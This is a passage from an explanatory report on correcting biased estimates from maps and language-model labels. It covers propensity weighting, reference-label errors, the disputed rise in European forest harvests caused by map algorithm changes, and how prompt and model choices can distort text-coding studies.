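
| Region and practice | Random splits | 5 km blocks | kNNDM (by distance) | Weighting alone | Weighted PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška, large parcels | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.186 | +0.058 | +0.065 |
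| Vaucluse, pilot region | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.158 | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| Hérault, large parcels | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.118 | +0.010 | +0.002 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, pilot region | +0.111 | +0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 | +0.048 |
| Osnabrück, large parcels | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.024 | +0.004 | +0.001 |

If a team labeled only large parcels, no way of splitting them will show how well the classifier does on small ones. Distance matching can't help much either, since an unlabeled small parcel may lie right beside a labeled large one.

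Tyukavina and colleagues say in the CEOS protocol that cross-validation evaluates a classification model, not the accuracy of the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues, who have developed cross-validation methods themselves, agree that only a probability sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy.

### Propensity weights and effective sample size

Weighting makes labels from neglected kinds of places count for more. Ideally each label's weight would be one divided by its chance of selection, but nobody knows those chances for a typical field campaign. The analyst estimates them with a propensity model, a classifier trained to tell labeled places from places drawn at random across the region. If the model gives a labeled place a probability q of belonging to the labeled set, the label's weight is (1 − q) / q.

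Suppose a team labels 900 fields in the lowlands and 100 in the hills, although half of the region's fields are in the hills. The analyst adds 1,000 unlabeled fields drawn at random from the region, 500 from the lowlands and 500 from the hills. Of the 600 hill fields in the combined data, 100 are labeled, so q is 1/6 and each hill label gets a weight of 5. Each lowland label gets a weight of 0.56. If the classifier is right about 95% of lowland fields and 75% of hill fields, its accuracy is 93% on the raw labels and 85% after weighting. The weighted figure is correct for the region.

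The cost is precision, because the result now leans on the 100 hill labels. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal, and it falls as a few labels account for more of the total weight. In the example it is 360. If the team had labeled only 10 hill fields, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 labels would be about 40.

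Zaytar and colleagues used the weights in two ways. Simple weighting computes macro-F1 from the weighted labels alone. Weighted PPI first estimates macro-F1 from the classifier's predicted probabilities for 5,000 random parcels, then corrects the estimate with the weighted errors on the labels. Across all regions and practices, both methods reduced the average systematic error from 0.053 to 0.016. The typical error in a single run fell less, from 0.057 to 0.043 with simple weighting and 0.040 with PPI, so nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The 95% intervals from weighted PPI contained the true score in 89% of runs overall and in 85% under the most damaging practices.

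Knowing how the team chose its fields did not reduce the typical error of the weighted estimates. The researchers gave the propensity model the variable behind each practice, such as parcel size, instead of a general summary of the satellite data for each parcel. The model became better at separating labeled parcels from the rest, but the weights became more concentrated. Under the most damaging practices, the effective sample size averaged 10 to 34 out of 1,000, compared with 48 to 95 when the model used satellite data. The typical error rose to 0.061, slightly worse than with no weighting. Even weights based on the true selection chances did no better in a typical run than those estimated from satellite data, though they left less systematic error.

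However, a large effective sample size does not mean the estimate is good. Unweighted labels always have the largest possible effective sample size, and here they had the largest bias.

Weighting also requires an assumption that the data can't test. Among places with the same predicted chance of being labeled, the classifier must make the same kinds of errors in labeled and unlabeled places. Suppose the team in the example reached only hill fields beside a track, and the classifier is right about 85% of those but only 75% of hill fields overall. The weighted accuracy would be 90%, when the true accuracy is 85%. The analyst could not detect this error because the hill fields away from tracks have no labels. Song and colleagues advise researchers to defend such assumptions with the study's design and outside knowledge. Weighting would also fail if the team never entered the hills, because there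 would be no hill labels to weight.

### Roadside labels in Kenya

Zaytar and colleagues then applied weighted PPI to three Kenyan datasets, where no register supplies the true values. The largest change was for Helmets, a dataset photographed from roads with helmet-mounted cameras. Each photograph produced two labels about 20 meters apart, one marking the field as crop and the other marking the camera's position on the road as non-crop. A classifier trained to separate crop from non-crop scored 0.93 with random splits and 0.76 with 5 km blocks. Weighted PPI estimated its macro-F1 across the region at 0.61.

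All of the non-crop labels lie on roads, while trees cover 44% of the region. A classifier can do well on these labels by telling fields from roads, without learning to tell fields from forest. Roadside sampling could be harmless in Europe but harmful here because the European classifiers only had to distinguish one crop from another, and the simulated teams labeled both.

The estimate of 0.61 is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The 2,478 labels have an effective sample size of only 20, and 8 of them carry half the weight. The weighting also overcorrects. Trees and shrubs cover 63% of the region, but their share of the weight rose from 14% to 89%. Grassland covers 20% of the region but got less than 1% of the weight. But weighting lowered the estimate in all 30 repeated runs, so 0.93 is probably too high, though the correct value is unknown. For the other two datasets,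 the changes were small and varied in direction from run to run.

### A correct mean with a biased slope

Weights that work for one target quantity can fail for another. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) shows that a correction can get an average right and still bias a regression slope.

Suppose a map overstates forest loss by 5 percentage points on wet land and understates it by 5 points on dry land. Half of the region is wet and half is far from a road, in every combination equally. A researcher wants to compare loss far from roads with loss near them. The map happens to get this comparison right, because its errors cancel both near roads and far from them. The 1,000 reference labels are distributed like this:

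| | Wet | Dry | Average error in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a road | 400 | 100 | +3 points |
| Near a road | 100 | 400 | −3 points |

Half of the labels are on wet land and half are far from a road, as in the region, so an analyst who checks these two shares will find nothing to reweight. The average error over all 1,000 labels is correctly zero, so the estimate of average loss is fine. But the correction lowers the estimate far from roads by 3 points and raises the estimate near roads by 3 points. This adds a bias of 6 points to the comparison between the two areas, which needed no correction.

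Errors that vary with the explanatory variable bias a slope, so the weights must also match the share of wet land within each distance group. In Shirota's simulation with 400 labels, 95% intervals from weights designed for the mean contained the true mean 95% of the time but the true slope only 26% of the time. Matching the combinations of wetness and distance, or designing the weights for the slope, raised the slope's coverage to 95%.

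The effect was milder in real data. Shirota took 2,665 sites in Estonia from LUCAS, the EU's land survey, hid most of their labels and tried to recover how woodland changes from west to east using a satellite map. One set of weights matched the sample to the population on the map's values and location. Its coverage for this slope fell from 93% with 100 labels to 90% with 250 and 86% with 500, because more labels narrowed the interval around the same biased value. Weights designed for the slope using the same information gave coverage of 92%, 95% and 96%.

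No method was best for everything. Weights that matched only the map's average happened to work well for this slope. One correction designed for slopes had 96% coverage for the slope with 250 labels, but only 22% for the mean. If the analyst knows each site's chance of selection, weighting each site by the inverse of that chance removes this kind of bias for both means and slopes, but it made the interval somewhat wider in the Estonian test.

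### Errors in the reference labels

Wrong labels bias an estimate even when the sample is perfectly random, and the bias is worst for rare classes. In the clearing example, 384 of the sample points on land mapped as uncleared were in fact uncleared. If the people interpreting the images had mislabeled 1% of these points as cleared, or about four points, the estimate would have risen from 7,800 to 8,750 hectares.

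In general, if a class has a true share θ, the share that the labels show is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

where s is the share of the class that interpreters recognize, and f is the share of everything else that they wrongly assign to it. The table uses labels that are 98% accurate for both groups, so s is 0.98 and f is 0.02.

| True share | Share according to the labels | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | +396% |
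| 1% | 3.0% | +196% |
| 5% | 6.8% | +36% |
| 30% | 30.8% | +3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |

Errors that are equally likely in both directions cancel only when the classes are the same size. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber and colleagues (2023) make the same point about training labels.

An analyst who knows both error rates can reverse the formula, which is called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

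θ = (share according to the labels − f) / (s − f)

For the 1% class this gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 0.01, the correct value. But if the analyst believed that f was 1% instead of 2%, the answer would be 2.0%, twice the true value. The error rates must also come from the right units. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on how often users of an online platform see material that breaks its rules, warns against taking them from a convenience sample. Such rates will mislead if, for example, labelers make more mistakes on widely seen posts. The paper recommends checking a random part of the original probability sample instead and applying the same weights.

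Label errors are common. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which expert interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases. In another, interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall, but only 46% on disturbed land, compared with 94% on water. Disturbed land is rare, and it is the class that a government tracking deforestation cares about.

Errors in the reference labels can also raise or lower a map's accuracy score. The map usually looks less accurate than it is if the label errors are unrelated to its own, but it looks more accurate than it is if interpreters tend to make the same mistakes as the map. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation of several maps whose true accuracies ranged from 80% to 93%. Each map had its own set of reference labels and shared half of the errors in that set. Whichever set was used to score the maps, the map that shared its errors ranked first, even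 when another map was up to 13 points more accurate.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), AI assistance seemed to help people without specialist training annotate medical images when their annotations were scored against the original reference standard. When the researchers scored the same annotations against the consensus of an independent panel of radiologists, the benefit was small and not statistically significant. They attribute the difference to disputed labels in the original standard, and found no sign that the model shared those labels' errors.

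The CEOS protocol recommends improving the labels before collecting more of them. It reports that 100 labels that are 99% correct give a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 that are 95% correct. The larger sample has almost no random error, but its size does not reduce the bias from its wrong labels.

The protocol recommends that interpreters use better data or a more careful method than the map maker did, and that they label each point without first seeing the map's class for it. Several interpreters should label each point independently, then discuss the points they disagree on. They can record how confident they are, but analysts should keep the doubtful points, because dropping them would leave only the easy ones. Any remaining disagreement can be included in the margin of error. A few hundred points labeled to a near-perfect standard can show how often the ordinary labels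 are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong at the same points as the map. The simplest adjustments for label errors assume that these errors are unrelated to the map's, and the protocol cautions that adjustment only partly removes the effect of bad labels.

For some subjects, even experts can't provide a trusted label. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements of each unit instead. This method depends on assumptions about how the measurements' errors are related.

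### Labels that the model has already seen

As the house-price test showed, the correction is too small when a team trains the model on its reference labels. If the agency had trained its language model on the same 500 complaints, the model might overstate billing errors by only half a percentage point in those complaints, compared with two points in complaints generally. The agency would then report 29.5%, when the truth is 28%. A team can prevent this by using separate labels for training and correction, or by using cross-prediction.

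Neither of them helps if the training and reference labels share a mistake. Suppose the same interpreters label both sets and mislabel shade-grown coffee, which grows under a canopy of trees, as forest. The model learns the mistake, so the reference labels agree with the map and the rectifier shows no error to correct. This is why Tyukavina and colleagues advise against using part of the training data as the reference sample, even if that part was drawn as a probability sample. They rate independence highest when people from a separate organization produce the reference labels without seeing the map.

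Reference points do not have to be far from training points. Training locations are part of the mapped region, so an estimate that excludes them and their surroundings applies only to the rest of the region. However, if the training and reference labels come from the same clusters, such as a few sharp images or survey sites, each cluster should be used for only one of the two.

### Random samples or weights

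A probability sample is worth insisting on because the researcher sets the chances of selection and doesn't have to estimate them. This avoids the risk of a wrong propensity model, and the same labels can be used to estimate areas, accuracy scores and regression slopes. Such samples are also more feasible than people often assume. For example, Jiang and colleagues labeled all the plots for their map of South American tree crops from very high-resolution images on Google Earth.

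The case for weighting is that many researchers can't get such a sample. Large ecological databases grew from whatever people happened to record. Telling one crop from another often takes a visit to the field, and in some areas visits are dangerous or very expensive. Surveys of people have a similar problem. Costs and refusals are rising, so national statistical offices are exploring web panels, mobile phone records and other sources whose selection process is unknown, according to *nonprobsvy* (2025), a paper on software for such data. Pollsters already estimate each respondent's chance of taking part and weight accordingly, a practice that *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) calls pseudo-weighting. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends PPI in the same way, so that labels from one population can improve estimates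 for another.

Probability samples also have gaps in practice, since a team may fail to reach some of its random points, but the damage is limited. If a team misses 10% of the points, and the map's average error there differs by 10 percentage points from its average error elsewhere, ignoring the missing points shifts the estimate by one percentage point. With a convenience sample, the unvisited places may be most of the region, so the same difference in error could shift the estimate much more.

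The effective sample sizes in the crop-map study are a strong argument for drawing even a small random sample. Under the most damaging European practices, 1,000 convenience labels had an effective sample size below 100 after weighting, and the 2,478 Helmets labels had an effective sample size of 20. If errors are about equally variable everywhere, 100 random labels would give estimates at least as precise without a propensity model. Each random label would cost more, particularly where someone has to visit the field, but a team that can afford thousands of roadside labels can probably afford 100 random ones. The convenience labels would still be useful for training, which doesn't require a probability sample. The team could also add them to the reference sample, though Tyukavina and colleagues report that this generally improves precision only slightly.

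For past years, an analyst may have no choice but to weight old labels. Nobody can go back to see what grew in a field in 2005, and the satellite images of the time may be too coarse to tell. The analyst should then report the effective sample size with the estimate, as Zaytar and colleagues recommend, and leave out any kind of land that has no labels.

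## Trends when the model or sensor changes

Governments often care more about whether a country's forest loss is growing than about how much forest it loses in a year. A biased data product can still show this trend if the bias stays the same. For example, a map that always detects 60% of felled land, with no false detections, understates every total but still gives the correct percentage changes. When its makers improve the map, it detects a different share of felled land, so the percentage changes are no longer all correct.

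Suppose loggers fell 100 units of forest every year. A map that detects 60% of the felling shows 60 units. After an upgrade, it detects 80% and shows 80 units, which looks like a 33% increase even though the loggers did nothing new. Leaving false detections aside,

mapped area after / mapped area before = (true area after / true area before) × (detection rate after / detection rate before)

If felling really rose by 10% at the time of the upgrade, the map would show a 47% increase (1.10 × 1.33), and nobody could tell from the map alone how much of that was real.

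An upgrade can also cause a temporary spike in recorded felling. If land that the old version missed is still bare, the new version may detect it and date the felling to the wrong year. If it picks up 10 missed units from each of the two years before the upgrade, the map shows 100 units in the first year and 80 in each year after that.

### The reported surge in European harvests

*Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015* (Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) reported a sharp rise in logging across 26 EU countries. The team worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They took each year's forest loss from the Hansen map, removed what they attributed to fires and major windstorms, and treated the rest as harvest. The area harvested per year was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015. Harvested biomass, estimated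 by combining the losses with a biomass map, increased by 69%. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase in area.

These figures came from counting pixels. Ceccherini and colleagues acknowledged that the map might be inconsistent around 2011, but considered the result reliable because the jump came five years later. They thought growing demand for wood was the most likely cause.

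The finding mattered for climate policy because forests offset about 10% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Ceccherini and colleagues warned that if harvesting continued at the new rate, other sectors might have to cut their emissions further for the EU to reach climate neutrality by 2050. The Joint Research Centre's policy brief, *Recent and abrupt increase in forest harvesting in Europe*, attributed the rise mostly to more intensive forest management. The EU was then preparing a new forest strategy, and the study's critics wanted the evidence re-examined before it influenced the debate over that strategy.

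### The critics and the first correction

*Nature* published two critical comments and a reply in April 2021. In one comment, *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021), including Peter Potapov, who had helped develop the map, argued that the map had become more sensitive, with a major improvement in 2015. They found similar jumps after 2015 in temperate forests in Asia and North America. In Italy, the harvested area on the map rose and fell with the map's measured accuracy. Ceccherini's team had checked for false detections but not for missed losses, and had counted some damage from insects and storms as harvest.

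In *Quantifying forest change in the European Union* (2021), Wernick, Ciais and colleagues cited national data from Sweden and Finland showing that harvests rose by only 10–11%. They also objected to comparing a few years of economic expansion with a short earlier period.

Palahí and colleagues put the increase in timber harvest across Europe at about 6%. Bangor University's *Is forest harvesting increasing in Europe?* summed up the dispute as 6%, not 69%. The 6% covers all timber, while the 69% covers mainly clear-cuts, where loggers remove most or all of the trees at once. That difference doesn't fully explain the gap. The JRC team estimated that the biomass it detected in 2011–2015 was about half of the total harvest. If that half grew by 69% and the rest stayed constant, the total would still rise by about 35%.

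Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues argued in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021) that a more sensitive map should have shown increases everywhere, whereas only 10 of the 26 countries had statistically significant increases. They also noted that the map's sensitivity in Italy had changed about fourfold around 2011 without producing a jump in their series. Both arguments are weakened by the fact that an upgrade need not affect every forest equally. Weisse and Potapov explain in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* (2021) that the upgrades made little difference where large clearings dominate, as in the Brazilian Amazon. In European and North American temperate forests, the data after 2015 detect more selective logging.

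The reply's more important contribution was a reference sample of 5,337 points in Sweden and Finland. Interpreters examined the points in high-resolution images and used Landsat images to date each harvest. They counted a point as harvested only if it had lost more than half of its tree cover. The stratified estimator gave a 35% increase in annual harvested area, plus or minus 16 percentage points, compared with 54% from pixel counting.

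That sample suggests that the size of the increase depends heavily on how loss is defined. Near-total clearing, where more than 90% of the tree cover had gone, made up 72% of the mapped loss in the first period and 54% in the second. Multiplying these shares by the mapped area per year shows that near-total clearing increased by only about 15%. That calculation ignores losses the map missed, and the 90% threshold may be too strict because foresters in northern Europe often leave some trees standing in a clear-cut. Still, much of the 54% increase in mapped loss came from partial losses, which the map had become better at detecting.

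### The test against forest inventories

*Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, 2022) tested the map against the Finnish and Swedish national forest inventories. Field crews return to the same plots every five years and record whether anyone has felled trees there, roughly when, and whether it was a final felling or a thinning, which removes only some of the trees. The test used more than 120,000 observations from about 44,000 plots. For each year, the paper calculated the share of felled land that the map had detected.

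That share rose abruptly after 2015 in both countries. The mapped area of final felling stayed fairly stable, while the mapped area of thinning grew considerably. Recalculating the later years as if the detection rate had not changed removed the abrupt increase.

A later paper says the original study reported harvest increases of 54% for Finland and 36% for Sweden, and that these were too high by 188% and 851%. That implies corrected increases of about 19% and 4%. The errors of 188% and 851% sound more dramatic than the difference in harvest because they are relative to the corrected increases, which are small. The corrected figures still include thinnings and false detections, so they aren't estimates of how much harvesting grew.

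| Measure, 2016–2018 compared with 2011–2015 | Country | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel count, as given in the JRC team's reply | Sweden and Finland | 54% |
| JRC team's reference sample | Sweden and Finland | 35% ± 16 points |
| Mapped area with near-total clearing | Sweden and Finland | about 15% |
| National harvest data | Sweden and Finland | 10–11% |
| Mapped area at a constant detection rate | Finland | about 19% |
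| Mapped area at a constant detection rate | Sweden | about 4% |

The two reference datasets disagree more sharply than the table shows. In the JRC team's sample, the map's producer's accuracy for harvested land barely changed, from 83% to 84%, while its user's accuracy fell from 84% to 75%, so the correction came mostly from false detections. Breidenbach and colleagues, however, found a large change in detection. They attributed the disagreement to the dates in the JRC labels. If an earlier felling became visible in Landsat images only after 2015, an interpreter would assign it to the wrong period, and the label would have the same error as the map.

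Their own labels have a similar weakness. They used the map's date for a felling when both the map and the field crew had recorded it, and they acknowledge that this could bias estimates of the harvested area.

The argument continued in 2022. Ceccherini's team objected that an inventory places few plots on felled land, that fewer observations were available for 2016–2018, and that taking harvest dates from the map added uncertainty. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues replied that their confidence intervals already reflected the number of plots and that using the map's dates could only make the map look better. They also said that the JRC interpreters had dated harvests from composite Landsat images, which can show the wrong year where clouds hid the ground. The JRC team maintained that Landsat could safely supply the dates because the algorithm had changed, not the satellite.

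### What each side conceded

The JRC team accepted that the change in the map had inflated their result. In *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini described the original findings as "partly rectified", with an increase about one third less steep. They regretted that the original abstract had not made clear that the study mainly detected clear-cuts. The team also stressed in their reply how uncertain the link to wood demand was, but still held that clear-cutting had increased.

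They applied the one-third reduction to the whole EU, although they had sampled only two countries. Neither team produced a sample-based estimate for the other 24. In France, where the original study reported a 30% increase, Picard, Leban and Guehl (2021) found no basis for concluding that the wood harvest had grown (*Recent increase in European forest harvests as based on area estimates*).

The critics accepted that harvests had risen somewhat and conceded part of the JRC team's complaint about documentation. Palahí and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet published a full account of the algorithm changes, and Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledged that the inconsistency may not have been well known. Weisse and Potapov published their explanation on April 28, 2021, the same day as the comments and the reply.

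Some people already knew about the break, however. The JRC reply lists a progress report from the Forest Declaration (2020) among publications that used the map without mentioning a break after 2015, but a note in that report warns that changes in method in 2011 and 2015 may have raised the estimates for recent years. The map's download page had also warned in 2015 that newer satellite data might detect more loss.

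### Evidence from a reprocessed series

In 2023, the map's makers released a separate series for Europe that applies one method to every year from 2001 to 2021. To build it, Turubanova, Potapov and colleagues (*Tree canopy extent and height change in Europe, 2001–2021*, 2023) trained a model on laser measurements of tree height and applied it to the entire Landsat archive. Europe's tree canopy grew by nearly 1% over the two decades but shrank after 2016. In Fennoscandia (here Norway, Sweden and Finland), it was 3.5% smaller in 2021 than in 2001. Turubanova and colleagues say the recent decline is consistent with official statistics on growing timber harvests and with worsening storms, fires and insect damage.

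So the change around 2016 gives the JRC team some support. But canopy area also depends on regrowth and natural damage, so its decline doesn't confirm a 49% rise in harvesting. The project's reference sample can't confirm or refute that rise, because it provides average canopy removal for 2001–2011 and 2012–2021, and the disputed jump falls within the second period.

The evidence as a whole best fits a modest rise in felling that the more sensitive map made look much larger. According to Science Norway's *Has there really been a recent increase in logging*, the harvest in Norway, Sweden and Finland had fluctuated around 150 million cubic meters a year for 15 to 20 years. If clear-cut area had grown sharply without a matching increase in timber, loggers would have had to move to much sparser forest, which is unlikely in countries that mostly grow trees in even-aged stands. Even a modest rise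 could matter for climate policy. The JRC reply cites projections by EU countries in which 17% more harvesting goes with an 18% smaller forest carbon sink.

### A map with several breaks

The global map has kept changing. Global Forest Review's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* gives this history:

| Years of loss | Method |
|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | Original algorithm, covering the whole period at once |
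| 2013–2014 | Model that looks for changes within a four-year interval |
| 2015–2017 | Landsat 8 images and yearly detection, with regional and local calibration |
| 2018–2022 | Newly processed Landsat data and an improved detection algorithm |
| 2023–2024 | Added data from a separate alert system to help with late-season losses |

Weisse and Potapov told users in 2021 that the method had changed little after 2015. Anyone who relied on this would now find another break at 2018. The two accounts also differ on when Landsat 8 images came into use; Weisse and Potapov give 2013.

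The 2023 change can distort a trend even if the map eventually finds the same amount of loss. Suppose a country loses 100 units a year, and clouds delay the detection of the last 10 until the following year. Each year's map shows 90 units lost that year plus 10 from the year before, for a total of 100. If a new alert system detects all losses on time, its first year shows 110, because the map includes all 100 units from that year plus the 10 delayed from the year before. Later years return to 100.

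The map's providers suggest smoothing the series with a three-year moving average. This helps with delays and cloudy years, but it can't remove a lasting change in sensitivity. If such a change raises the mapped loss from 60 to 80, the average goes from 60 to 67, 73 and then 80, so the false increase remains but looks gradual.

Weisse and Potapov also announced a version 2.0 of the Global Forest Change data that would apply one algorithm to every year. The usage notes in the University of Maryland's *Global Forest Change 2000-2023* say that version 2.0 has no confirmed delivery date, and Google's data catalog still lists the release that runs to 2025 as version 1.13. The usage notes also tell users not to calculate definitive areas from pixel counts, and repeat the 2015 warning that nobody has fully validated the results that use Landsat 8.

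### Labels, reprocessing and overlap runs

The most dependable safeguard is to collect reference labels in every period and estimate the map's error separately for each. A single correction for the whole series fails for the same reason that a pooled rectifier fails to correct a policy effect. In the example with 100 units of felling in each period, the mapped areas are 60 and 80 units. Dividing both by the average detection rate of 70% gives 86 and 114 units, which leaves the false 33% increase unchanged. Dividing each area by the detection rate for its own period, 60% and then 80%, gives the correct 100 units in both.

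The dates of the labels must come from a source that did not change along with the map, such as dated aerial photographs or felling records. There must also be many labels. The JRC team used more than 5,000 points and still had a margin of error of 16 percentage points, too wide to detect a real increase of 10%.

Reprocessing means running the newest version of the algorithm over the whole archive, as Turubanova and colleagues did for Europe. This removes breaks caused by changes in the algorithm but can't improve the old images. Satellites collected fewer than 100,000 images worldwide in 2012, between the end of Landsat 5 and the launch of Landsat 8, compared with more than 250,000 a year recently. The same algorithm may therefore miss more in 2012 than in 2020.

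When reprocessing everything would cost too much, the makers can do an overlap run, processing the same year with both the old and new versions. If the old version finds 60 units of felling and the new one finds 80, the difference comes from the change of version. An analyst can multiply the earlier figures by 80/60 to put them on the new scale. This assumes that the ratio is the same in other years, which may not hold if the mix of thinning and clear-cutting has changed. The ratio also needs to come from the region under study, since the upgrades affected some forests more than others. An overlap run only compares the two versions, so the analyst still needs reference labels to know how much felling there was.

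### When a provider updates a language model

The same problem can arise when a government agency uses a language model that a company updates during a study. In the billing complaints example, the model flags 300 of every 1,000 complaints, but only 280 mention a billing error. Suppose the true share is the same the next year, but the provider has updated the model. The new version misses 30 of the 280 and wrongly flags 10 others, so it flags 260. The agency would report that billing complaints had fallen from 30% to 26%. Checking for a drop in accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the new version is slightly more accurate than the old one (96.0% compared with 95.2%).

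Applying the old version's correction to the new version's estimate would increase the error. Subtracting the old version's two-point error from the new version's 26% gives 24%, which is four points below the true 28% instead of two.

If staff instead label 500 random complaints each year, and the model version in use also codes them, the agency can correct each year's estimate separately. Both estimates then average 28%, and the margin of error for the change between them is about 2.6 points. If an update comes partway through a year, the agency needs to correct the periods before and after it separately, with enough labels for each.

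Overlap runs and reprocessing are easier with text than with satellite images, because a stored complaint doesn't change. If the agency had the new version recode last year's complaints, it would find 26% in both years and learn that the fall wasn't real. It can also recode the same 1,000 stored complaints every month. A shift in the results larger than the model's normal variation between runs would suggest that the model or its settings had changed, even if the provider hadn't announced a change.

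Freezing the model prevents this kind of break. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed, though they may later withdraw them. An agency that downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It should also keep the instructions and settings unchanged, since altering them can change the error rates.

A frozen model can still become less accurate. If companies introduce a new kind of fee and customers complain about it in unfamiliar words, the model may miss those complaints, and billing problems will seem to decline while they are growing. An overlap run can't detect this if both versions miss the same complaints. To detect it, the agency would need staff to label a new random sample.

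## Text and survey answers produced by language models

Researchers use language models to produce data about people in two ways. In the first, the model labels texts that people wrote, such as speeches, news articles or complaints. In the second, the model gets a short description of a person, such as a 45-year-old married nurse with a degree, and predicts how that person would answer a survey question.

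A model coding a complaint reads the same text as a human coder, so it could in principle match the human on every complaint. But a model predicting a survey answer has only a few facts about the person, and people who share those facts often answer differently. No model, however capable, can tell those people apart.

### Reference labels and disagreement

The reference label for a predicted survey answer is the answer the person actually gave. For coded text, it is the code a trained person assigns using a codebook, the written rules that define each category. Coders disagree because whether a post is hostile or a sentence is polite is partly a matter of judgment, and the researcher has to decide how to handle their disagreements.

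Researchers can drop texts that human coders disagree on, as Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did in *Large Language Model Hacking* so that they could treat the remaining human codes as free of error. They can also average the coders' ratings. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) asked five people to rate how similar two passages were in meaning and used the mean rating as the label.

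How a researcher handles posts that coders disagree on changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose coders agree on 800 of 1,000 posts and call 80 of those hostile. They split on the other 200, and a majority of coders calls 100 of those hostile. Dropping the disputed posts gives a hostile share of 10%, while a majority vote over all the posts gives 18%. A researcher who wants to describe all the posts therefore has to keep the disputed ones in the reference sample.

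### Choosing the prompt after seeing the result

Unlike someone who uses a published forest map as is, a researcher who codes text with a language model can rewrite the prompt (the instructions given to the model), switch models or redefine a category, and have a new dataset within hours. Even a researcher acting in good faith can easily keep making changes until the result looks right.

Different prompts can produce very different results. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had the language model Mistral code whether texts were against abortion. The share coded as "against" was 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could have defended either prompt, but both shares were far below the 67.5% found by human coders.

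Baumann and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from 21 published datasets, which included tweets, party manifestos and survey responses, and had 18 models label the texts using five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one.

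| Source of the codes | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall rate of wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

False positives are expressed as a share of the hypotheses for which the human codes showed no significant difference, and missed and reversed effects as shares of the hypotheses for which the human codes did show one. The overall rate weights the two sets of hypotheses equally.

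Larger models missed fewer effects, but none of the 18 had a false-positive rate below 25%. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, because random mistakes rarely create a difference between two groups. So the models' errors must often have differed systematically between groups. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by about 40% on average.

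High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions. In one task, some codes with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. No style of prompt offered much protection either. Whether the prompt included examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in where errors occurred. This is compatible with the abortion example, because changing the prompt can change a result a lot even if no one kind of prompt is reliably better.

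Baumann and colleagues calculated these error rates by treating the result from one set of human codes as the truth, although that result is itself an estimate. Error rates approached 70% for effects near the threshold for statistical significance, where small changes in the data can change whether a result is significant. The team reports that its results largely held up when it allowed for this uncertainty. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably code more accurately. But the overall error rate fell only from 37% to 32% between the Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so there is little reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

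The study also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a misleading result by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98% of those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and for 68% at least one reversed it. The 94% figure is less alarming than it sounds because every hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 99% of the hypotheses would have had at least one. With only the seven best models, the figure fell from 94% to 70%. Still, anyone can cheaply try 90 combinations and report one of them, whereas hiring 90 teams of human coders would be impractical.

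Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. They therefore warn against automating a task just because people find it easy. The advice is sensible, but the test was weak because they had already removed many of the disputed texts, so agreement was perfect in most of the tasks where they could measure it.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes an easier check, "inter-prompt reliability", which is the rate at which a model assigns the same codes when the researcher rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. A low rate clearly indicates a problem, but a high rate is less informative because a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

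### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning (DSL), a correction for regressions whose outcome is coded from text. The researcher draws a probability sample of the texts for human coding. Some texts, such as those the model flags, can have a higher chance of selection than others. But the researcher cannot send coders only the texts the model labels with low confidence, because the coders would then miss its high-confidence errors.

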